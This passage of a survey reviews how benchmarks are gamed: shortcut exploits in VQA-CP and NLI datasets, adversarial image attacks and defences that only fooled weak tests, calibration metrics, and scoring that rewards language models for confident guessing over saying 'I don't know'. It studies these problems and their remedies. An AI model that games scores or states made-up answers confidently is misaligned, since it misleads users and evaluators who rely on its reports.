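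The procedure groups questions that share both their first few words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but a question with the answer "black" goes into a different group. Each whole group is then assigned to either the training set or the test set. In one version, "tennis" was the most common answer to "What sport" questions in the training set, and "skiing" was the most common in the test set. The designers made sure nearly all the words and answers in the test set also occurred somewhere in the training set. They argued that a system that relies on the image should recognise black even if most of the things in its training questions were white.

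Existing systems did much worse on VQA-CP, a rearranged version of VQA v2, than on the original. The 2016 contest winner's score fell from 59.7% to 36.3% overall, and from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes-or-no questions. This was strong evidence that it had relied on the usual answers. Researchers then started designing methods to raise VQA-CP scores, which rose steadily.

The problem was that the test set now differed predictably from the training set. In an invented example, each set has 100 questions that start with "Is there a". The answer is "yes" to 90 and "no" to 10 in the training set, and the reverse in the test set. The table compares three strategies.

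| Strategy | Score on questions like those in training | Score on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always give the usual training answer, "yes" | 90% | 10% |
| Look at the picture, and be right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| Always give the opposite of the usual answer, "no" | 10% | 90% |

The second strategy beats the first, as the designers wanted. But the third beats both without using the images, and a researcher who knows how VQA-CP was made can think of it immediately.

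*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) showed that this worked on the real dataset. Its test program ignores the picture, reads only the first few words of the question and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. The program got 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, compared with 72.8% and 31.1% for the best published methods the paper listed. It scored almost nothing on the remaining questions, which have many possible answers.

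They also made an ordinary trained system discard the answer it ranked most likely. Its score on yes-or-no test questions rose from 43.0% to 82.4%, but its overall accuracy on questions held back from the training set fell from 64.7% to 30.9%.

Few researchers had set out to do anything so crude. Several methods trained a second model on the questions alone and penalised the main system for relying on the same clues. A mild penalty may encourage a system to use the picture, but a strong one can push it towards the opposite of the usual answer. Researchers normally adjust such settings on a separate set of questions, called a validation set. VQA-CP had no official one, so many of them used the test set, which favours strong penalties. To check that a method still worked on ordinary questions, they usually trained it again on VQA v2. The damage doesn't show in that check because "yes" and "no"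 are about equally common in VQA v2, so the penalty has little effect.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with their own penalty. At a high setting, it raised the overall VQA-CP score from 38.8% to 55.4%, above the 52.0% of the best published result they listed. Accuracy on questions held out from the training set fell by more than 10 points. With retraining on VQA v2, the drop appeared to be less than 3 points.

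Teney and colleagues called this an example of Goodhart's law, and their review of flawed practices included some of Teney's own earlier methods. With a milder penalty, accuracy on the harder questions, those without a number or yes/no answer, rose from 44.0% to 46.0%. They thought this might be a real improvement, though it was far smaller than the gains in the headline score. They recommended that researchers concentrate on these questions and test the same trained system on ordinary questions too. For future datasets, they suggested several kinds and degrees of change between training and test, so that knowledge of any one change would be harder to exploit.

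### Items written to fool current models

Another remedy was to have people look for the shortcuts. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) wanted an inference test that would last longer than earlier ones and expose the weaknesses of the best models. They gave each worker a short passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but a current model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people checked the items that fooled the model. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and had workers try to fool it.

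In one item, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but no stock phrase signals that it does.

The first round targeted BERT, and the second and third targeted RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The scores below are for these two models and XLNet, another leading network of the time. All three models were trained on the same data, which included items from all three rounds. Random guessing scores 33% on each round.

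| | SNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 90.4% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 91.8% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

All three models did far worse than on SNLI, so the workers had found weaknesses that the models shared. But RoBERTa, the best on SNLI and in round 1, scored below XLNet in the two rounds that workers had written to fool RoBERTa. The method also didn't remove every artifact. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8% in those rounds, about two points less than one given the passages as well. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the items were. It also means that most of RoBERTa's above-chance score could have come from the hypotheses alone.

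In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public website where people could try to fool models at inference, question answering, judging the sentiment of a text and detecting hate speech. The researchers wanted the test to keep changing as models improved. In the first rounds, between 33% and 44% of the items people wrote were confirmed to have fooled the model. TruthfulQA, a later test of truthfulness, also selected questions by trying them on an existing model.

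Bowman, by then at New York University, was among the critics. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) objects that such tests reward models for differing from the target model, even if they are no better. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with no question missed by both. If a designer keeps only the questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% and the second 100%. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the data used to build the target model, so that the new model makes different mistakes. Selecting for errors also removes questions that test skills the target has mastered, so a later model could lack those skills without anyone noticing.

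Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested part of this objection by using 18 models in turn to filter out the easy items from four existing datasets. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and the filtered sets contained too many items on which human annotators had disagreed. Much of this evidence concerns automatic filtering, which differs from asking people to write new items. In smaller experiments with Adversarial NLI and a similar set for question answering, they again found signs that the target model was disadvantaged most, but cautioned that there were too few such datasets for firm conclusions.

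Kiela and colleagues had anticipated several of these problems. They proposed having people write items against a mixture of different models, and testing new models on every round as well as on good fixed datasets. They admitted that nobody can write items against models that don't exist yet. Each Adversarial NLI item also cost about a dollar, compared with 50 cents for a checked SNLI item.

Such items are less certain to make good training data. Adding the Adversarial NLI items and those from one other dataset to RoBERTa's training data hardly changed its SNLI score, while adding the adversarial items alone raised its accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. But in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models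 trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. The objection about the target model therefore counts most against using these tests to rank models, and they are still a good way to find out what a particular model gets wrong.

### Later uses

The scores in these studies come from models from 2015 to 2021 and do not show what current systems can do. By 2021, Phang and colleagues' best model scored 93.1% on SNLI, which left little room to measure further progress. The Dynabench project released *Dynatask* (2022), software that lets other researchers set up their own tests and revise them once models saturate them.

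*Lost in Inference* (2024) has since returned to the older datasets SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate large language models. Other researchers have had language models write inference items in place of the Mechanical Turk workers, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that these items have giveaways too. A classifier that had learned the giveaways in one model's items did better on items from other models than on SNLI, so the models may write in some of the same ways.

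Researchers also still use SNLI to test methods for removing artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) used it to test a training method that gives less weight to examples a system could answer from the hypothesis alone. The strongest signs of contradiction were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

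## Robust image recognition: small perturbations and changed photographs

SNLI and VQA were meant to require understanding, and researchers found the shortcuts afterwards. Work on robust image recognition started from a known failure. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a leading neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels very slightly. People typically saw no difference, but the network gave the wrong label. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an adversarial example.

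A robust system keeps working when its input changes. To measure robustness, a benchmark designer has to decide which changes count. Some designers allowed any change to a photograph as long as no pixel's value changed much. Others tested networks on photographs that were blurred, unusual or newly collected.

### A limit on every pixel

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs in ten categories, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If δ is the list of changes somebody makes to these numbers, its size in the lp norm is:

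‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the lp norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The larger p is, the more the biggest change dominates, and with p = ∞ the norm is the size of the biggest change. If three numbers change by 3, −4 and 0, the l2 norm is 5 and the l∞ norm is 4. The lp-ball of radius ε around a picture x contains every picture x + δ for which ‖δ‖ₚ is at most ε.

Researchers have mostly used p = ∞. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 steps out of 255, so an attacker may change a colour value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and may change all 3,072 values in a picture at once. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the ball.

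Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this kind of score in 2014. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, says they meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Because changes within the ball are so small that they shouldn't turn a cat into a dog, researchers can also reuse the original label for any picture in it, without paying people to label new ones. Two teams that use the same photographs, p and ε can compare their results directly.

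Robust accuracy is exactly defined, but nobody can check every picture in the ball, and no practical method gives the true score for large networks. Testers instead run an attack, a program that searches the ball for a picture the network gets wrong. The network fails on a photograph if the attack finds such a picture, but the attack can miss one that exists. The measured score is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and it can rise because the network has improved or because the attack works badly.

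### Defences that defeated the test

Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. A defence can block these attacks by making the gradient useless, even though the network would still misclassify some slightly altered pictures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. Their stronger attacks overcame six of these completely and one partly. Some designers had disrupted the gradient on purpose, but it can also happen by accident.

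Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The share of defence papers that did this rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but the tests improved less than this rise suggests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the published defences they chose, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They contacted all the teams, and every team that replied accepted the result.

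The gains reported for these defences were mostly against weak attacks, so this part of the research had shifted towards doing well on the test. It would still be unfair to conclude that the designers were gaming the score. A researcher who has spent months on a defence has to try just as hard to break it, and succeeding ruins the paper. Tramèr and colleagues also allow that some of the underlying ideas may have merit.

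By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created the public leaderboard *RobustBench* to try to fix this. Its organisers test each network themselves with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another, each on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed to fool the network. AutoAttack has no settings that need tuning, so a team can't get a good score by tuning it badly.

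The organisers also excluded networks without usable gradients, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, because no standard attack tests these reliably. They recognised that this could bias the leaderboard, but preferred reliable scores to accepting every method. This seems reasonable, given how many of the excluded kinds had failed under closer testing.

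Researchers can design networks to withstand a fixed set of attacks in particular. The organisers therefore invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and added an automatic warning for suspicious results. Both were needed because AutoAttack could still overestimate a network's robustness. The designers of one network had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and the organisers lowered it to 7.4% by running one of the four attacks more times from different starting points.

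By 2021 the top entries on the leaderboard were all versions of adversarial training. In this method, developers run an attack while they train the network and teach it the right label for each picture the attack produces. Athalye and colleagues had tested an early version from 2018, one of the two defences in their study that didn't depend on a disrupted gradient.

### Whether anyone would attack this way

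Many papers on defences presented the small-change problem as a matter of security. Gilmer and colleagues examined this claim by asking who the attackers were. In more than fifty papers they found roughly the same rules, under which an attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only within an lp-ball. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but found no convincing example.

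Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Such an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and fools every car. Wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream boxing matches do try to fool automatic filters, but they crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original picture to stay close to.

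The lp norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will see a one-pixel sideways shift of a whole picture, but for most pictures the change is large in every lp norm.

Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can often succeed by submitting unaltered photographs until the network gets one wrong, since every network makes some mistakes on ordinary photographs. Many defences made this easier by increasing the number of such mistakes. In one comparison the researchers reproduced, a defended network was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

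Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The best defence at the time had withstood every attack within its l∞ limit, which caps how much each pixel can change. When the researchers ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew random lines across the digits, and typically needed only six tries to cause a mistake.

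Carlini, Athalye and colleagues replied to this criticism in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Goodfellow also co-wrote. They agreed that the lp rules are "highly limited" and don't match real threats, but thought the restricted problem was worth solving first because a network that fails against small changes would almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. They also gave reasons for studying it that don't involve criminals. For example, if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may succeed.

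This reply justifies using the score to find out that a network is *not* robust. Whether researchers should also try to raise the score depends on whether the solutions carry over to other problems, as Goodfellow had hoped in 2014. Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign of this by 2018. The best methods trained directly for the lp score, and the resulting networks seemed no safer against other kinds of change.

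### Progress on the toy problem

The research has made progress within its own rules. Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% for the 2018 version of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The best entry on RobustBench reached 66.56% in 2021, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leading figure as 75.28%. The table shows the network that Bunzel lists as most robust in each of three RobustBench rankings. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and the ImageNet ranking uses a smaller perturbation limit of 4 steps out of 255.

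| | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network on unaltered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

An attacker can still fool the best network on about a quarter of CIFAR-10's pictures, with changes most people would struggle to see. Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The gap in the table is partly due to the better designs of the best ordinary networks. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. A developer deciding whether to use a robust network would want this comparison, but papers on robustness rarely report it, and RobustBench doesn't include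 ordinary networks for making it.

The newest network in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, which suggests that researchers moved on before solving the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the earlier defences, describe this shift in *Position*. They judge that even robustness to small lp changes remains "largely unsolved" after a decade, and that the field has turned to language models, where success is harder to define. An attacker can give a language model any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

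Rando and colleagues discuss the view that this is an improvement because researchers are at last working on the attacks that people really make. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even if nobody can measure it precisely. But for research meant to increase scientific understanding, they recommend smaller, well-defined problems like the lp-ball. They fear that researchers who can't solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vague one. This is a good argument for measurable problems in general, but it doesn't answer Gilmer's complaint about this one, because a precise and difficult problem may still not lead anywhere else.

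There is some evidence that robustness to small perturbations carries over to other changes in images. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also did better on noisy versions of its pictures and on newly collected ones. However, those networks were often more accurate on the original pictures too, which could explain much of the pattern. Most were far less confident in their answers than their accuracy justified, and many were worse than ordinary networks at noticing pictures unlike anything in their training data. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. More recently, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers from the leaderboard.

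### Corrupted, difficult and redrawn pictures

Outside the laboratory, images are more likely to be degraded by fog than altered by an attacker who knows the network's gradient. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wanted to measure classifiers' average performance under ordinary disturbances and to show which classifiers are preferable where safety matters. They made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital compression, to ImageNet's photographs.

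They found that, after adjusting for accuracy on clean pictures, newer networks were hardly more robust to common disturbances than AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Years of competition on the original test had done almost nothing to improve this kind of robustness. They also found that one defence against adversarial examples made a network much more robust to common disturbances, even though attackers had already got past it, so a method can fail on the lp score and still be useful.

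ImageNet-C uses a fixed, public list of corruptions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that this list leaves out rotations, shifts and objects that partly hide other objects. A developer who adds artificial noise or blur to the training pictures may get a better score on ImageNet-C without making the network any better at handling the changes it leaves out.

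Hendrycks and other researchers next looked for unaltered photographs that were hard to classify. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) they introduced ImageNet-A, and tried to exclude pictures that a network could classify using "simple spurious cues", such as the grass around a cow. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) presents hard, unaltered photographs as a practical problem, in contrast to more theoretical ones.

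The designers downloaded labelled photographs from websites and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used network. They discarded the ones it classified correctly. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that they also discarded the ones it got wrong with low confidence. After checking the rest by hand, they had 7,500 photographs in 200 categories.

This is the same approach as in Adversarial NLI, and it had a similar side effect. When other researchers plotted scores on ImageNet-A against scores on ImageNet, they found a sharp bend at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point ImageNet-A scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. A large gain on ImageNet-A may therefore show mainly that a network has overtaken ResNet-50, which the designers used to filter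 the images.

In 2020 Hendrycks and another group of colleagues added ImageNet-R (R for "renditions"). It has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. They wanted to know whether a network could still recognise an object when its texture and fine detail were different, as people usually can.

### New photographs for an old test

The mildest change is to collect the test set again. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, did this for ImageNet, producing a set of photographs now known as ImageNetV2. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their rankings largely held. People classified both sets about equally well, so the new photographs weren't simply harder for everybody.

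This result made robustness harder to measure. If better networks do better on every test, a developer can raise a score on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-R just by building a more accurate network. Researchers often took such a gain as evidence that a special method had made the network robust.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a way to separate the two. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and plotted each network's accuracy on the original test, acc₁, against its accuracy on a changed one, acc₂. For 78 networks whose developers had made no special effort at robustness, the points lay close to a line. The line gives a baseline, β, which is the score one would expect on the changed test from a network's score on the original. A network's effective robustness, ρ, is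 how far it beats this expectation:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

In the table below, the accuracies come from an example by Taori and colleagues, and the expected scores are invented.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 80% | 90% |
| Changed test | 75% | 76% |
| Expected on the changed test | 69% | 81% |
| Effective robustness | +6 points | −5 points |

Network B would rank above Network A on a leaderboard for the changed photographs. But it does worse on them than other networks with similar accuracy on the original photographs, so its developers didn't make it robust. Network A keeps much more of its accuracy when the photographs change.

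Effective robustness can also mislead on its own, because a method could make a network worse on both tests and still move it above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculated relative robustness, which is the network's accuracy on the changed test with the method minus its accuracy without it. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

Most methods for making networks robust gave no effective robustness on photographs with natural changes, such as those in ImageNetV2 or in a set showing household objects in unusual positions. Scores on artificial changes, including noise, blur and adversarial examples, were at best weak predictors of scores on natural ones. A developer who improved a network's score on a benchmark such as ImageNet-C had usually improved little besides its handling of artificial corruption.

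Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on sets of neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people, and counted a network as right only if it classified every frame in a set correctly. On two such tests, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. So the toy problem did carry over to one natural situation, the one most like it. But adversarial training reduced accuracy so much that adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on these tests than the same network without it.

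The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Several networks trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains scored above the line. The gains were small, between 1.1 and 2.1 points in three leading cases, and some networks with huge training sets showed none. One trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the line.

"The Many Faces of Robustness", which introduced ImageNet-R, disputed part of this. It reported that some artificial changes to the training pictures helped networks recognise paintings and cartoons, but did little for several other natural shifts. This makes it doubtful that robustness is a single property that one test could measure. The result is compatible with Taori's finding that artificial tests *often* fail to predict natural ones, but it counts against giving up on artificial changes and tests altogether.

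### Specialised methods and broader data

Other researchers had been trying to solve the problem with better training methods. In domain generalisation, a network learns from several kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then has to classify a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Researchers had proposed many methods, which often encouraged the network to rely on features shared by all the training kinds, and had reported steady gains.

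Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that the papers weren't comparable, because they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final version of a model. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, which runs nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. One method was ordinary training, which pools all the pictures and minimises the average error. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented it carefully, it matched the best published results on all the datasets.

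Developers who are supposed to know nothing about sketches shouldn't use them to choose the final version of a model. Doing so undermines the test, as tuning on VQA-CP's test questions did, because sketches are then no longer an unknown kind of picture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the final version.

Their result suggests that much of the reported progress had come from stronger networks, more careful tuning or convenient choices, and that researchers had been improving scores without getting closer to the intended property. It doesn't prove that specialised methods can't work. DomainBed gave later methods a stricter comparison. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) compared a new method with 18 others on it, using the same automatic search for settings, but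 the researchers still couldn't reproduce DomainBed's original numbers exactly with the published code.

A much larger improvement came from outside this research. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the description that fits it best, for example "a photo of a banana", so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. In its report, OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that was trained on those photographs and had the same score on the original test.

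| | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Since the two networks do equally well on ImageNet, higher ordinary accuracy can't explain the difference. The last row exaggerates it, because the designers of ImageNet-A picked photographs that a network similar to the ResNet-101 got wrong. The gain on ImageNet-R isn't exaggerated in this way, and it is far larger than any gain Taori and colleagues had seen from a special method.

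OpenAI then trained CLIP further on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Its ImageNet score rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average score on the changed tests fell slightly, so training for the benchmark did not make the model more robust.

Later experiments by other researchers suggested that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training pictures, and less from its use of language. Developers have since trained similar networks on other web collections, some with billions of pictures, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes many of them in its comparison.

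How much this counts as a solution depends on what the designer wanted. The web is full of paintings and cartoons, so CLIP's training data probably included thousands of drawn bananas before anyone tested it on ImageNet-R. That is enough for somebody who needs a classifier that works on drawings. But researchers in domain generalisation had asked whether a network can handle a kind of picture it was not trained on, which is harder to test when the training data includes nearly every kind.

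## Calibration and saying "I don't know": how scoring rules reward guessing

A system will make mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of pictures or questions, but it is still useful if it signals which of its answers are doubtful. Image classifiers attach a confidence to each label, and language models can state one in words. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Some benchmark designers try to encourage calibration by comparing confidence with results. Others let a system decline to answer (abstention) and penalise wrong answers.

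### Expected calibration error

The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a system's answers into bins by confidence, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on. In each bin m, the tester compares the average confidence, conf(m), with the share of right answers, acc(m). The ECE is the average gap, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

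Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose two systems each label 100 photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and each gets 70 right.

| | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 70% on all 100 | 95% on 40, 55% on 60 |
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 40 of the 40, 30 of the 60 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 points |
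| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.15 |

System C has a perfect ECE, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which mushrooms to eat. System D has a worse ECE, although a picker could have relied on all 40 of its highest-confidence labels. This ranking is an artifact of ECE, because a developer can get a perfect score by measuring how often a system is right and having it report that number as its confidence every time.

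*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized the measure. It found that modern networks were less well calibrated than older ones even though they made fewer classification errors, so years of competition on accuracy had not also produced well-calibrated confidence.

Their favourite remedy was temperature scaling. A network first gives each label i a raw score zᵢ, and a formula then turns these scores into probabilities:

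pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. If two labels have raw scores of 3 and 0, the network is 95% confident in the first at T = 1 and 82% confident at T = 2. Developers choose T after training, using held-out labelled examples. Changing T doesn't affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, because the label with the highest score stays the same.

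Temperature scaling took little computation and worked well, and many researchers developed variants. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) uses it as the main baseline, and describes a version that gives each category its own temperature and chooses the temperatures to minimise the ECE directly. Research on the method continues, for example in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). This work brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy on average, which is useful. But rescaling adds no information about which answers are wrong, and with two labels it doesn't even change which photographs get the highest confidence.

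The ECE also depends on the bins. If a tester puts all of System D's answers into one bin from 50% to 100%, its average confidence is 71% and its accuracy 70%, so its ECE drops from 5 points to 1, because its overconfidence on hard photographs and underconfidence on easy ones nearly cancel out. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE instead. If every answer has its own bin, a well-calibrated system whose confidence is always about 70% shows a gap of 30 points when it is right and 70 when it is wrong, for an ECE of about 42 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma showed in 2019 that binning can make networks look better calibrated after temperature scaling than they are.

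### What the Brier score repairs

The Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. For each answer, the tester takes the difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages the squares. If a system has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of q, its expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

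The first term on the right is smallest when q = p, so a system does best by stating its true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The second term is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so a system also gains by separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. System C loses 0.21 points through the second term, while System D loses 0.15, plus 0.0025 through the first term because its stated probabilities differ slightly from the true ones.

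A system can improve its Brier score by knowing more as well as by being better calibrated, so it is best to report accuracy next to it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does this for 15 language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of the questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score of the models, at 0.103. A human tester who got only 70.5% right scored 0.105, which would have put them in the top three. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% every time.

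### Why guessing pays

In most tests, language models aren't asked how confident they are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

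They trace such answers first to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will make up at least about 20% of birthdays. Developers could correct this in later training by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model's chance of being right is c, an answer earns c points on average, so guessing scores better than leaving a blank even when c is 1%.

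Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. The average value of answering is then:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 in one place.) A model that is 60% sure should therefore abstain, because answering would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, but at 80% it should answer, because the average rises to 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points.

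Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a designer can test several. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that such scores are the building blocks of proper scoring rules. Suppose a model answers exactly when its confidence exceeds t. If a designer multiplies its score by 1 − t and averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the result is half the difference between its accuracy and its Brier score. Accuracy here means the share of questions it would get right if it answered all of them. Testing a model at every threshold is therefore equivalent to asking for its confidence and applying the Brier score.

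### How leading benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks prominent on popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

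Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but developers follow these closely. Some other tests, such as the social bias test BBQ, do reward abstention.

Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already use, and state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. They compare this to exams that tell students how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess or abstain depending on how harmful a mistake would be. They don't think another hallucination test would solve the problem, because a developer who teaches a model to abstain may do better on that test but worse on all the others.

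### SimpleQA: three grades and a choice of scores

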